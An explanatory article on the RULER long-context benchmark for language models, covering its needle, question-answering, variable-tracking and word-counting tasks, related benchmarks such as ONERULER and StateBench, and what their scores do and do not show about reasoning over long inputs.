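# The RULER long-context benchmark and whether such tests measure reasoning

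## Why long inputs are tested, and where RULER came from

RULER is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It measures how well a model stays accurate as its input grows from about ten pages to more than three hundred. Hsieh, Sun and other researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA introduced it in the paper *RULER* in April 2024. A program generates the tasks, and most of them amount to finding planted text. Researchers disagree about whether a good score on such tasks shows that a model can reason over a long document.

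### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The Decoder, a technology news site, equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 100,000 words, and Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, puts 200,000 tokens at around 500 pages.

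The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text used to train the model. The window must also hold the model's answer and any reasoning it writes out first, so the room for input can be smaller than the advertised figure. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model but a maximum input of 922,000, because 128,000 tokens are allowed for output.

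Context windows have grown quickly. In September 2023 a window of 100,000 tokens was a selling point, and Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) described it as room for hundreds of pages of technical documentation or an entire book. By that November, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens and Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000. Google went from 32,000 to a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 and tried ten million in research. In Google's *What is a long context window?*, one of the project's leaders recalls that the original plan was 128,000. A million tokens is now ordinary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives that figure even for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the company's current models.

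All of these figures are limits on how much input the software will accept. A user can upload a 500-page file to a model with a large enough window without getting an error message, but the model may not answer as well from page 400 as from page 4. The length a model can use may be much shorter than the length it accepts, and only testing can show how much shorter. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count rises, an effect called "context rot". In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that performance still became less and less reliable as the input grew.

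### The needle test and passkey retrieval

The best-known test of usable length dates from November 2023, when the developer Greg Kamradt (2023) described it in *Needle In A Haystack*. The tester puts one stray fact (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack), asks the model for that fact, then repeats this with the fact at other depths and the text at other lengths. Kamradt's haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, mostly about startups. According to AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, the needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. Nothing else in the essays is about sandwiches in parks, so the model can answer correctly only by finding that sentence.

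Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo at every combination of 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report that recall began to fall in the longer texts when the fact lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. For Claude 2.1 he used 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Claude's accuracy fell as the text got longer. GPT-4 Turbo's weak spot fitted a pattern that Nelson Liu and colleagues had reported earlier that year. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), they found that models retrieved best from the start and end of the input and considerably worse from the middle.

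Passkey retrieval, also from 2023, is an even simpler version of the same idea. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), a paper on extending context windows without retraining, gives an example. The prompt begins by saying that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text. Then come a few filler sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow."), repeated for as many thousands of tokens as the tester likes. A statement somewhere in the filler gives the pass key as 60151, and the prompt ends by asking for the pass key.

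Developers took to these tests because they are easy to create and score. A program can insert a sentence containing a number into filler text and check whether the model returns that number, so no one has to write questions about a long document or read the answers. The tester can also choose any length. Most collections of questions about real documents were far too short for the new context windows. In a comparison by Hsieh and colleagues, the average input was about 8,000 tokens in L-Eval and LongBench and about 10,000 in ZeroSCROLLS. A model also can't have learned a random number in training, as it might have learned the answer to a question about a famous novel. The result is a single percentage or an easily read grid. Google still uses such results in its advertising. Google Cloud's *Long context* promises developers "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" from Gemini's million-token window.

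However, nearly every model came to score close to 100% on the needle and passkey tests. *LLM Maybe LongLM* had already described passkey retrieval as easy and far from real use, and noted that almost all models pass it within the length they can handle, including models with no training in following instructions. Hsieh and colleagues ran both tests on 17 models. With 32,000 tokens of input, 16 of the 17 found the pass key at least 99% of the time. One of them, a small model named LWM with an advertised window of a million tokens, scored 100% on both tests at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Yet its average over all of RULER's tasks fell from 82.3% at 4,000 tokens to 65.0% at 128,000. The needle and passkey scores alone would not have shown that decline or distinguished LWM from GPT-4, which also scored 100% on both.

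Low needle scores were also hard to interpret. Willison reported that, shortly after Kamradt's run, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on its own version of the test from 27% to 98% by ending the prompt with the first words of a reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Anthropic attributed the low score to the model's tendency not to answer from a sentence that clearly did not belong in the document. If so, Claude 2.1 had often found the inserted sentence but not used it in its answer.

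Something similar may have happened with GPT-4. The version whose recall slipped in Kamradt's grid later scored 100% at every length when Hsieh and colleagues tested it on the same author's essays. They had replaced the sandwich sentence with one about a "special magic number", and they also ended each prompt with the opening words of the answer. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, although the two tests also used different grading methods.

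### Finding, aggregating and reasoning

People use models on long documents for different tasks, and the needle test covers only one of them, finding information. For example, a lawyer might upload a 300-page lease and ask when it expires. One sentence holds the answer, and it probably shares a word or two with the question. Once the model finds that sentence, it only has to copy out the date. A needle test is a simplified version of this task.

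Finding the main complaints in a thousand hotel guest reviews requires aggregation, because no single review contains the answer. The model has to process most of the reviews, treat "noisy" and "the traffic kept us up" as the same complaint, and keep something like a running count. If it skips a third of the reviews, it will still produce a plausible list, and the hotel manager will have trouble noticing that the complaints are in the wrong order.

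The lawyer then asks whether any two clauses of the lease conflict. Clause 12 allows the tenant to sublet after giving notice. Clause 88, two hundred pages later, forbids anyone but the tenant to occupy the premises. Both clauses are clear, and either would be easy to find for someone who knew to look for it. But the lawyer hasn't mentioned subletting or occupation, and to find the conflict, the reader must work out that a subtenant allowed by clause 12 would break clause 88 by moving in. That last step is reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion the text doesn't state.

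The three overlap in practice. A model that cannot find clause 88 will not notice the conflict, however well it reasons, so a model that fails at finding will probably fail at the other tasks too. Success at finding is much less informative, because it doesn't show what the model can do with the clauses it finds. Aggregation doesn't always involve much reasoning either. Counting how often each word occurs in a long list requires going through the entire list, but no inference. A test can therefore cover the whole input and still test almost no reasoning, which matters a good deal for interpreting RULER scores.

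### What RULER was meant to add

The Decoder criticised needle scores on practical grounds when Gemini 1.5 appeared. Google reported hit rates of up to 100% for the new model, but in Google's own figures GPT-4 Turbo also scored perfectly up to 128,000 tokens, even though it was known to be unreliable at summarising and analysing long texts. Hsieh and colleagues started from the same discrepancy. They wrote that the needle test is indicative of only "a superficial form of long-context understanding". They wanted to add tasks that go beyond searching while keeping a test that can be any length, can be marked automatically and doesn't let models rely on memorised facts.

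RULER has 13 tasks in four categories. The retrieval tasks are easier and harder versions of the needle test. Multi-hop tracing requires the model to follow a chain of references through the text, and aggregation requires it to pick out the most frequent words, as a stand-in for summarising. For question answering, Hsieh and colleagues took existing questions about short passages and surrounded the relevant passages with irrelevant ones. Testers can set the length and difficulty of every task. In the published runs, each model faced 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, or 39,000 questions for a model tested at every length. Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks on which most models did reasonably well at 4,000 tokens, so that a fall in the score at greater lengths would reflect the length.

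The results confirmed the researchers' suspicion about advertised windows. All 17 models were advertised as having windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met RULER's fixed pass mark at that length. RULER uses this mark to determine a model's "effective length". The results were already useful to developers choosing a model, because they separated models that had tied for the top score on the needle test.

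Critics soon called RULER superficial too. Eight of its 13 tasks are variants of the needle test, and the other five are also artificial, or at least artificially lengthened. In June 2024 another research group released NoCha, which tests whether models can judge claims about entire novels. The largest share of the claims, though not necessarily a majority, require what the group called "global reasoning over the entire book". Android Central's *Is Gemini's expanded context window as useful as we thought?* quotes the group's finding that no model with openly available weights beat random guessing, despite strong results on synthetic benchmarks (program-generated tests such as RULER). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which led the RULER ranking and averaged at least 94% at every length, scored 48.1% on NoCha.

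That striking contrast does not isolate reasoning. A model may fail to judge a claim about a novel because the evidence is scattered over many chapters, because the evidence shares no words with the claim, or because the inference itself is difficult. Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER as a convenient check on behaviour and advise against preferring it to more realistic settings such as NoCha. They also admit that they could not verify whether tracing variables or counting words is a valid proxy for real work with long texts.

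A model that does badly on RULER at 64,000 tokens probably should not be trusted with a contract of that length. It is harder to judge from a high score how well a model can reason over long inputs.

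## RULER's retrieval and question-answering tasks

Ten of RULER's 13 tasks depend on finding text. Eight are needle tasks, and two ask ordinary questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. These ten make up more than three quarters of the average, so they largely determine what a high RULER score means.

### The eight needle tasks

Every needle in RULER is a sentence that pairs a key with a value. In "One of the special magic numbers for cedar is: 4071836", the key is "cedar" and the value is the number. The prompt opens with an instruction to memorise the magic numbers in the text and ends with the question "What is the special magic number for cedar mentioned in the provided text?" The model has to match the key in the question with the same key in the text and copy the value beside it. Researchers have studied this kind of matching, called associative recall, since the 1980s.

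Hsieh and colleagues chose this formula over Kamradt's sandwich sentence because it is easy to extend. A program can change the key, give it several values or generate thousands of such sentences, and all eight tasks use this formula. The table shows the settings of the published runs, illustrated with invented words and numbers.

| Task | Haystack | Planted pairs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
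| Single needle in noise | "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and so on, repeated | cedar: 4071836 | 4071836 |
| Single needle in essays | Paul Graham's essays | cedar: 4071836 | 4071836 |
| Single needle with identifier | Paul Graham's essays | cedar: 3f0c9a7e-41d2-4b8e-9c55-0a6be1f7d213 | The whole identifier |
| Four keys | Paul Graham's essays | cedar: 4071836; violin: 9920415; harbour: 1538802; pepper: 6604179 | For "harbour": 1538802 |
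| Needles only, numbers | Other needles | Word and number pairs from start to finish | The number for one given word |
| Needles only, identifiers | Other needles | Pairs of identifiers from start to finish | The partner of one given identifier |
| Four values | Paul Graham's essays | cedar: 4071836; cedar: 9920415; cedar: 1538802; cedar: 6604179 | For "cedar": all four numbers |
| Four queries | Paul Graham's essays | cedar: 4071836; violin: 9920415; harbour: 1538802; pepper: 6604179 | For all four words: all four numbers |

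The single needle in noise is the passkey test, and the single needle in essays is close to Kamradt's original. The identifier version changes only the value, from a seven-digit number to a UUID, a string of 32 digits and letters that software uses to label records. This makes the value harder to copy, since one wrong character makes the answer wrong, but the needle is no harder to locate because the key is still an ordinary word.

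The multi-key tasks add distractors, which are other needles with the wrong key. Kamradt's sandwich sentence was the only needle in its haystack, so a model could pick it out because it didn't belong there. With four keys, the text has four out-of-place sentences, and only the key distinguishes the right one. In two versions the whole haystack consists of needles, so at 128,000 tokens the model has to search thousands of sentences that differ only in their keys and values. Hsieh and colleagues took both versions from earlier work. The version with identifiers comes from Nelson Liu and colleagues, who had reported that models do worse with information in the middle of long inputs. Its keys are as meaningless as its values, so the model has to compare long strings exactly.

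The four-value and four-query tasks test whether the model finds every requested value. RULER gives credit for each correct value in the answer, so a model that stops after the first match gets 25%. Extra wrong numbers don't lower the score. A lawyer looking for every clause about repairs in a lease needs the same completeness, but those clauses won't all begin with the same eight words, as the sentences in the four-value task do.

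None of the eight tasks requires an inference. Each question also repeats the key exactly as it appears in the text, a literal match that a later benchmark, NoLiMa, was designed to remove. Models still differ on the harder versions. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 averaged 84.8% over all eight tasks. It had perfect scores on the two easiest, so it averaged about 80% on the other six. Gemini 1.5 Pro never scored below 99.6%. Larger models did not always score higher. At 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 78.9%, and the 8-billion version averaged 92.6%.

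RULER reports one score for each length, whereas Kamradt's grids also showed the depth at which a model missed the needle. Two models with the same RULER score may have different weaknesses, since one might lose needles evenly throughout the text and the other only in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations.

### How Yi-34B failed

Hsieh and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens. They gave it harder versions of the tasks and inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The ways it failed are still worth knowing, although the model and its scores are long out of date.

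Yi-34B retrieved ordinary word-and-number needles almost perfectly. Its scores fell when the needle took other forms, and fell most when it was a 32-digit identifier. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the model sometimes failed to return all the digits. A test with short answers would not have revealed this copying failure.

Distractors did more damage. Yi's accuracy fell steadily as their number grew, and at 256,000 tokens it dropped by about 40 points when the haystack was made entirely of needles. Its wrong answers in that setting often came from sentences close to the right one. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that Yi could locate the rough area but not the exact key. Some of the drop may have occurred because 256,000 tokens is more than Yi's advertised window.

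Yi also returned incomplete lists. Its score dropped by about 15 points when the number of queries rose from one to eight. When one key had several values, it often gave the same value twice and left out others.

Newer models still have some of these problems. *RULERv2*, a successor suite from 2025, has tasks that progress from basic retrieval to problem-solving, with many keys, many values or many documents. All 31 models tested lost accuracy as the input grew, and even the best open-weight models struggled with basic retrieval and copying. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo-Skills toolkit reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from an average score of 91.2% at 8,000 tokens to 75.2% at a million, while an instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B fell from 87.3% to 36.1%. These averages include the problem-solving tasks, so the whole decline can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

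### Questions about buried paragraphs

RULER's question-answering tasks replace magic numbers with facts from Wikipedia. The questions come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which people wrote questions about single paragraphs, and from HotpotQA, whose questions depend on more than one paragraph. To the paragraphs that contain a question's answer, RULER adds random paragraphs from the same dataset until the input is long enough. The model gets these as a numbered list of documents, followed by the question and an instruction to give only the answer.

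Hsieh and colleagues call the question-answering category "a real-world adaptation" of the needle test. The question takes the place of the key, the paragraph with the answer is the needle, and the other paragraphs are the haystack. The label overstates how realistic the tasks are, because few people have reason to search hundreds of unrelated encyclopedia paragraphs in random order. But these are the only RULER tasks with questions written by people, and the wording of the question can differ from that of the text. For example, someone might ask when a bridge opened, and the paragraph might give the year the first cars crossed it.

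Hsieh and colleagues think this looser matching makes the questions harder than the needle tasks. The scores are lower. Even at 4,000 tokens, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only 81.9%. GPT-4 fell from 79.0% at 4,000 tokens to 59.0% at 128,000. Length can't explain much of the shortfall at 4,000 tokens, and some of it may come from the marking. The scoring program checks whether the expected answer appears in the model's reply, so it may give no credit for a correct answer in other words.

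HotpotQA is the part of this category that comes closest to reasoning. An invented question of the same type is "In which city was the director of the film *The Last Ferry* born?" One paragraph names the director as Anna Holm, and another gives her birthplace as Bergen. The question doesn't contain her name, so the model has to get it from the paragraph about the film and then use it to find the paragraph about her. None of the needle tasks requires the model to work out what to look for next.

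Still, this is two lookups in a row. Both paragraphs state their facts outright, and a model that has found them only needs to copy out "Bergen". In the lease, by contrast, neither the subletting clause nor the occupation clause states that the two conflict. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as which of two magazines is older, and these require a small inference after the lookups.

Some two-step questions may be answerable in one step. If the paragraph about Anna Holm mentions that she directed *The Last Ferry*, a model can find Bergen by searching for the film's title. The published scores don't show how often models could take such shortcuts. The main tables also average HotpotQA with SQuAD, so a reader can't tell how much harder the two-step questions were.

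One result suggests that the question-answering tasks measure something the needle tasks don't. Before settling on 13 tasks, Hsieh and colleagues tested eight models on 18 task versions and grouped the tasks whose scores rose and fell together. The question-answering tasks formed a separate group from the needle tasks. This doesn't establish that the difference is reasoning, because looser matching or memory could produce the same separation.

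A serious problem with these two tasks is that a model may answer from memory. It may have learned the facts from Wikipedia in training, and both sets of questions have been public for years. Hsieh and colleagues tested for this by giving Yi-34B the questions without any documents. As they added more distracting paragraphs, Yi's score fell towards its score without documents, so with very long inputs it benefited little from having the answer in the text. Some of its answers had nothing to do with the question, and some matched those it had given from memory.

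At 128,000 tokens, twice its advertised window, Mixtral-8x22B never found the pass key and found the needle in the essays only 24.2% of the time, yet it scored 40.8% on the questions. A model that misses a planted sentence three times out of four is unlikely to find the right paragraph in 40% of cases, so many of those answers probably came from memory. If so, a model can keep answering questions correctly after it has stopped making much use of the text. Testing every model without the documents would show how much of each score to discount, but Hsieh and colleagues report this check only for Yi.

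### ONERULER and the missing needle

All of RULER's questions have an answer somewhere in the text. The 2018 version of SQuAD, which Hsieh and colleagues cite, added questions that the passage does not answer. RULER's program never produces such questions because it starts from a paragraph that contains the answer. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced ONERULER, a multilingual version that allows for the answer to be missing from the text.

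ONERULER covers 26 languages, including English, Chinese, Tamil and Sesotho. Five of its seven tasks are needle tests, with a single needle, four keys, four values, two queries at once, or four needles that all have the wrong key. In that last task, the correct answer is "none". The other two involve counting words. Native speakers translated the instructions and a list of 100 words, at a total cost of $492. The haystack in each language is a book, such as *Little Women* in English and *Don Quixote* in Spanish. A model gets 50 questions per task in each language at each of four lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

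One change is an instruction, added to all of the needle prompts, to answer "none" if no such number exists. It appears even in tasks where the number is always there. Kim and colleagues ran the single-needle task with and without this instruction. At 128,000 tokens, adding it lowered average accuracy by 32%, although the haystack and the needle were the same. A common error was to answer "none", especially for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on its high setting.

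Kim and colleagues suspect that the sentence makes models too cautious, or that developers have trained them on needle tests in which an answer always exists. RULER's original prompts encourage models to answer, because they end with the first words of the reply, as Anthropic's revised prompt for Claude 2.1 did. A number is the natural continuation of "The special magic number for cedar mentioned in the provided text is". RULER therefore tests whether a model can produce the number when the prompt guarantees that there is one. Someone who asks a model whether a contract has a break clause can't give it that guarantee.

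The opening words are now optional in RULER. NVIDIA's documentation describes a setting without them, because they may not work with chat and reasoning models. Two models' RULER scores may therefore come from different prompts, and ONERULER's result suggests that a small change in wording can affect scores a good deal.

Other errors in ONERULER were stranger. A small Qwen model, given Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* in German, answered 1600 instead of the planted number. One of the characters lives at an altitude of 1600 metres. In one of the four-value tasks, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working, went through *Little Women* chapter by chapter, noting whether each had a magic number, but found only three of the four.

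Kim and colleagues found that language made a large difference, especially in long inputs. In the single-needle task, the accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000. The researchers think developers may use too little text in the smaller languages when they train models to handle long inputs. The language of the instructions also mattered. With an English book and 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered average accuracy over the needle tasks from 91% to 71%. With a Korean book and 128,000 tokens, switching them from Korean to English raised it from 61% to 78%.

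The ranking of individual languages is much less reliable. Over the two longest context lengths, Polish came first in the needle tasks with 88%, English sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. This led to claims that Polish was the best language for prompting AI. Marzena Karpińska, one of the researchers, rejected these claims in the Science in Poland article *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say*. She pointed out that the difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant and that the choice of book might explain it.

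The books are a weak point. Kim and colleagues wanted each to be long enough for an input of 128,000 tokens, but they list the Korean book at about 12,000 tokens and the Ukrainian one at about 41,000. The longest inputs in those languages presumably contain repeated or additional text. Inputs with the same number of tokens can also contain different amounts of text, because each model divides words into tokens differently. One Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. Kim and colleagues also ran the tests with identical texts for all models, and their conclusions about languages and models hardly changed.

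English ranked first instead in an earlier test, *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (2024), which covered seven languages and inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Models consistently did better in English than in the other six languages. The two studies used different texts and lengths, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a language's rank in such tests clearly depends on more than the language itself.

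Critics of RULER object to its focus on retrieval, and *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* calls the same focus in multilingual needle tests "myopic". ONERULER's two word-counting tasks, however, require more than finding a sentence, because the model must name the ten most common words in a long list. In the easier version, which uses RULER's settings, those ten words appear 30 times each and the rest appear three times each. Average accuracy in English was only 36.4%. In the harder version, the ten words appear 20 times each and the rest ten times each, and no model scored above 1%.

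Strict marking partly explains this. ONERULER marks a list with nine of the ten words as wrong, whereas RULER would give it 90%. On almost every list, o3-mini used up its allowance of 10,000 tokens before answering, and Kim and colleagues leave such cases out of the accuracy figures. Its nearly perfect score on the easier version at 8,000 tokens is therefore based only on the few lists it finished.

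## RULER's variable-tracking and word-counting tasks

Variable tracking, one of RULER's remaining three tasks, requires the model to list every variable name that leads back to a certain number. Hsieh and colleagues describe it as a minimal version of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The other two, the common-words and frequent-words tasks, require the model to name the words that occur most often in a long input.

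### Variable tracking

The task imitates a few lines of computer code scattered through irrelevant text. The first line assigns a number to a variable, which is a named slot for a value. Each later line gives a new variable the value of the previous one. The haystack is the filler from the passkey test, and the lines lie at various depths in it. With invented names, they might read:

```
VAR QLMRT = 48213
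VAR HDWKE = QLMRT
VAR BXNPA = HDWKE
VAR TUGOC = BXNPA
VAR ZFIYS = TUGOC
```

The model then has to find all variables with the value 48213, and the correct answer is all five names. Only the first line contains the number, so searching for it finds only QLMRT. To get the next name, the model has to find the line that copies QLMRT, which gives HDWKE, and so on down to ZFIYS. Each step from one name to the next is called a hop. The published runs used one chain with four hops, so every answer in *RULER Datasets Lamma3-Instruct*, a public set of test items with about 64,000 tokens each, has exactly five names.

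Coreference is when several expressions refer to the same thing. In a lease, "Ms Okafor", "the Tenant" and "she" may all be one person, and a reader who loses track of this can't tell who owes the rent. Variable tracking is much simpler because each line repeats the previous name exactly, whereas "she" shares no letters with "Okafor". The task is closer to a HotpotQA question, but with five lookups instead of two and random strings instead of facts.

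### A way round the chain

With a single chain, a model can probably get full marks without following it. Every variable assigned in the haystack belongs in the answer, so the model can list each name that comes after "VAR" without noticing that HDWKE got its value from QLMRT. The task is then a needle test with five needles, which are lines of code among thousands of sentences about grass and sky. The standard prompt also includes the number of names, because it ends with the opening words of the answer, "5 variables are assigned the value".

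The only other variable assignments are in a solved example at the start of the prompt. A model that added those names to its answer would lose no points, because RULER's scoring only checks whether the correct names are present.

This is an inference from the published settings. Hsieh and colleagues do not report testing for the shortcut. A model that lists all five names may well have followed the chain, but a perfect score doesn't show that it did.

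A second chain makes the shortcut less useful. Suppose the text also contains "VAR PMJAV = 90577", "VAR KESTO = PMJAV" and three more lines of that kind. There are now ten names, and only the chain links the line "VAR BXNPA = HDWKE" to 48213. A model that picked five of the ten names at random would score 50% on average. But a model that ignored the stated number of names and listed all ten would still score 100%, so the marking would also have to penalise wrong names.

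Yi-34B's scores fell considerably when Hsieh and colleagues lengthened the chains or added more of them. The decline with longer chains is hard to interpret, because a longer chain also means more names to list, and Yi left items out of its lists in the needle tasks too. Its errors with additional chains are more informative. Yi sometimes returned variables from the wrong chain, which hints that it collected assignments without following them, although a model that tried to follow the chain and lost track could make the same mistake.

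Tracing does not appear to be especially demanding in the standard setting. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 99.6% on variable tracking, compared with an average of 84.8% on the needle tasks. Cohere's Command-R-plus scored 97.2% and 65.7%, respectively. Part of the reason may be that lines of code stand out from the filler far more than one needle does from thousands of others.

Other models did worse on variable tracking than on the needle tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 70.4% on variable tracking and 92.6% on the needle tasks. LWM scored only 15.2% on variable tracking, although it found the passkey every time in the same filler text. The task therefore reveals failures that the passkey test misses. In Hsieh and colleagues' comparison of tasks, variable tracking and question answering each formed their own group. The difference may come from having to follow the chain, but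 listing five scattered items could also be harder than copying one.

### Common words

The common-words task gives the model a numbered list ("1. harbour 2. pepper 3. violin") that can run to thousands of entries. Ten words appear 30 times each and the rest three times each, as in ONERULER's easier version. The model has to name the ten frequent words.

The program lengthens the list by adding more uncommon words, while the ten common words always fill 300 entries. In a list of 3,000 entries, the common words make up 10%, and the rest consists of 900 different words. In a list of 24,000 entries, they make up 1.25%, and the rest consists of 7,900 different words. The common words' share shrinks as the input grows, much as the needle's does in a needle-in-a-haystack test, but each still appears ten times as often as any other word.

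A model can name the ten common words without going through the whole list, though it would need the whole list to count every word exactly. No uncommon word appears more than three times, so any word that appears a fourth time must be one of the ten. If the entries are in random order, each common word has about a 96% chance of appearing at least four times in the first quarter of the list. A model that used only that quarter would usually find nine or all ten of the words and score 90% or 100%. The task does require the model to keep track of repetitions over a long stretch of text, which no needle task does, but a high score doesn't establish that the model used the whole input.

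ONERULER's harder version largely removes this shortcut, because a reader can't be sure of a word until it has appeared 11 times.

### Frequent words

The frequent-words task uses what the prompt calls "coded text", made-up words with dots between them, and the model has to name the three most frequent. Here the frequencies fall off gradually. Hsieh and colleagues took the idea from Zipf's law, an observation about natural language according to which a few words account for a large share of any text. The share of the word with rank k is

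k^(−α) / ζ(α), where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

Dividing by the zeta function ζ(α) makes the shares add up to 100%, and α sets how steeply they fall. RULER uses α = 2, for which ζ(α) is about 1.645. The second-ranked word therefore has a share of 1/4 divided by 1.645, or 15.2%. The table compares this setting with a lower α.

| Rank | Role in the task | Share at α = 2 | Share at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
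| 1 | Noise | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| 2 | Correct answer | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| 3 | Correct answer | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| 4 | Correct answer | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | Most tempting wrong answer | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The top-ranked item is noise, apparently the dots, which the prompt tells the model to ignore. The three correct answers are the words ranked second to fourth, and the main difficulty is telling the fourth from the fifth. The fourth-ranked word occurs 56% more often than the fifth when α = 2 but only 40% more often when α = 1.5, so a small counting error is more likely to produce a wrong answer at the lower α. Consistent with this, Yi-34B did worse as α fell. Hsieh and colleagues ask for only three words because most models did badly with more, even in short inputs.

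These shares stay the same however long the text is. In 10,000 words, counting the noise, the fourth-ranked word occurs about 380 times and the fifth about 243 times. In 100,000 words, both figures are ten times as high. If the words are evenly mixed, the first 2,000 words will almost always have the same top three as the whole text, so a model could ignore the rest and still answer correctly.

Most models nevertheless did much worse on long inputs. On average over the two word tasks, GPT-4 fell from 99.0% at 4,000 tokens to 79.7% at 128,000, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 99.9% to 39.8%. The smaller Llama 3.1, despite its high needle scores, reached only 36.2% at 128,000. In the frequent-words task, at least, a short excerpt is enough to answer the question, so missing information can't explain the decline. The long input seems to disrupt something these models could do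 with a short one.

### Copied and guessed answers

Some of the low scores come from copying rather than miscounting. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's answers in the common-words task were strings copied from the sample item at the start of the prompt. It never did this with short inputs. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the sample, Yi copied the beginning of the list instead. They suspect the cause is "attention sinks", a tendency of language models to give a lot of weight to the first few tokens of an input, regardless of what they are. LWM and LongAlpaca also copied the sample, while models such as Mixtral did so less often.

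Mistral-7B sometimes ignored the list and answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are among the most frequent words in English. As in the question-answering tasks, the model fell back on what it had learned in training when the input became long.

A low score on the common-words task can therefore mean either that a model counted badly or that it copied the sample instead of counting. Copying is still a failure, and someone who gives a model a long report with an example of the desired summary on top might run into it. But it doesn't show how well the model could have combined the information in the list. The results table that Hsieh and colleagues keep with the RULER code also includes figures for FILM-7B from its own developers, who left the sample out of this task.

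### Word counts as a stand-in for summaries

The argument for using word counts as a proxy for summarising is that both depend on information from many places in the text. A model that loses count halfway through a word list might also misjudge which complaints are common in a thousand hotel reviews. A program can also check a word count against the right answer, which is harder with summaries because two good summaries of the same reviews may not share a single sentence.

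However, a summary has to pick out what is important, which is often not what is most frequent. If forty guests complain about slow Wi-Fi and one reports a smell of gas in the corridor, the manager needs to hear about the gas first. The word tasks don't test this judgement, because the words differ only in frequency.

The repeated words in RULER's word-counting tasks are identical strings, so a model can match them without understanding them. If hotel guests all complained about noise in different words, counting exact words might not reveal the shared complaint.

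Guests' reviews can also contradict each other, while entries in a word list cannot. If some guests praise the breakfast and others call it dreadful, a good summarizer would mention that opinions differ, or might work out from the dates that the breakfast got worse after a change of chef.

A score on the word tasks, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can summarise. Someone who has just finished a novel can usually summarise the plot but could hardly name its ten most frequent words, and a model with a low score might likewise keep track of a report's main points while losing count of individual strings. The tasks are probably more useful as a warning. If a model could combine scattered information at 4,000 tokens but not at 128,000, it would be unwise to trust its summary of a document that long without checking, though only tests on summaries of real documents can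 show whether its summaries get worse too.

### StateBench and values that change

In RULER's variable-tracking task, a variable keeps the first value it is given, so QLMRT stays 48213 throughout. Facts in real documents often change, as do variables in computer code. *StateBench* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of a new benchmark, gives the example of a mystery novel in which "John gave Mary the knife" just before a murder, so a reader who remembers only that John had a knife will suspect the wrong person.

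Researchers call this ability state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which presents the benchmark, divides state tracking into four levels by the kind of change involved. The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows how to break any system with a finite number of states into simple parts, roughly as one factors a number into primes. The table gives an invented example of each level and the results for the four commercial models the researchers tested: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

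| Kind of change | Example | Result | What the answer depends on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: later lines repeat the first value | a = 4; a = 4 | a is 4 | Any line that sets a | Strong |
| Overwriting | a = 4; a = 7; a = 2 | a is 2 | Only the latest update | Strong |
| Adding to the old value | a = 4; a = a + 3; a = a + 5 | a is 12 | The last fixed value and every addition since | At chance once inputs reach 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
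| Swapping | a = 4; b = 9; c = 1; swap a and b; swap b and c | a is 9, b is 1, c is 4 | The swaps, in the right order | At chance once inputs reach 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

All four levels can occur in the amendments to a lease. If an amendment sets the rent at 1,400 a month, it replaces all earlier figures, so the reader only has to find the latest one. If several amendments each raise the rent by 50, the reader must find them all, but their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when tenants swap parking spaces, as it does in the last row of the table, where doing the second swap first would leave a with 1 instead of 9.

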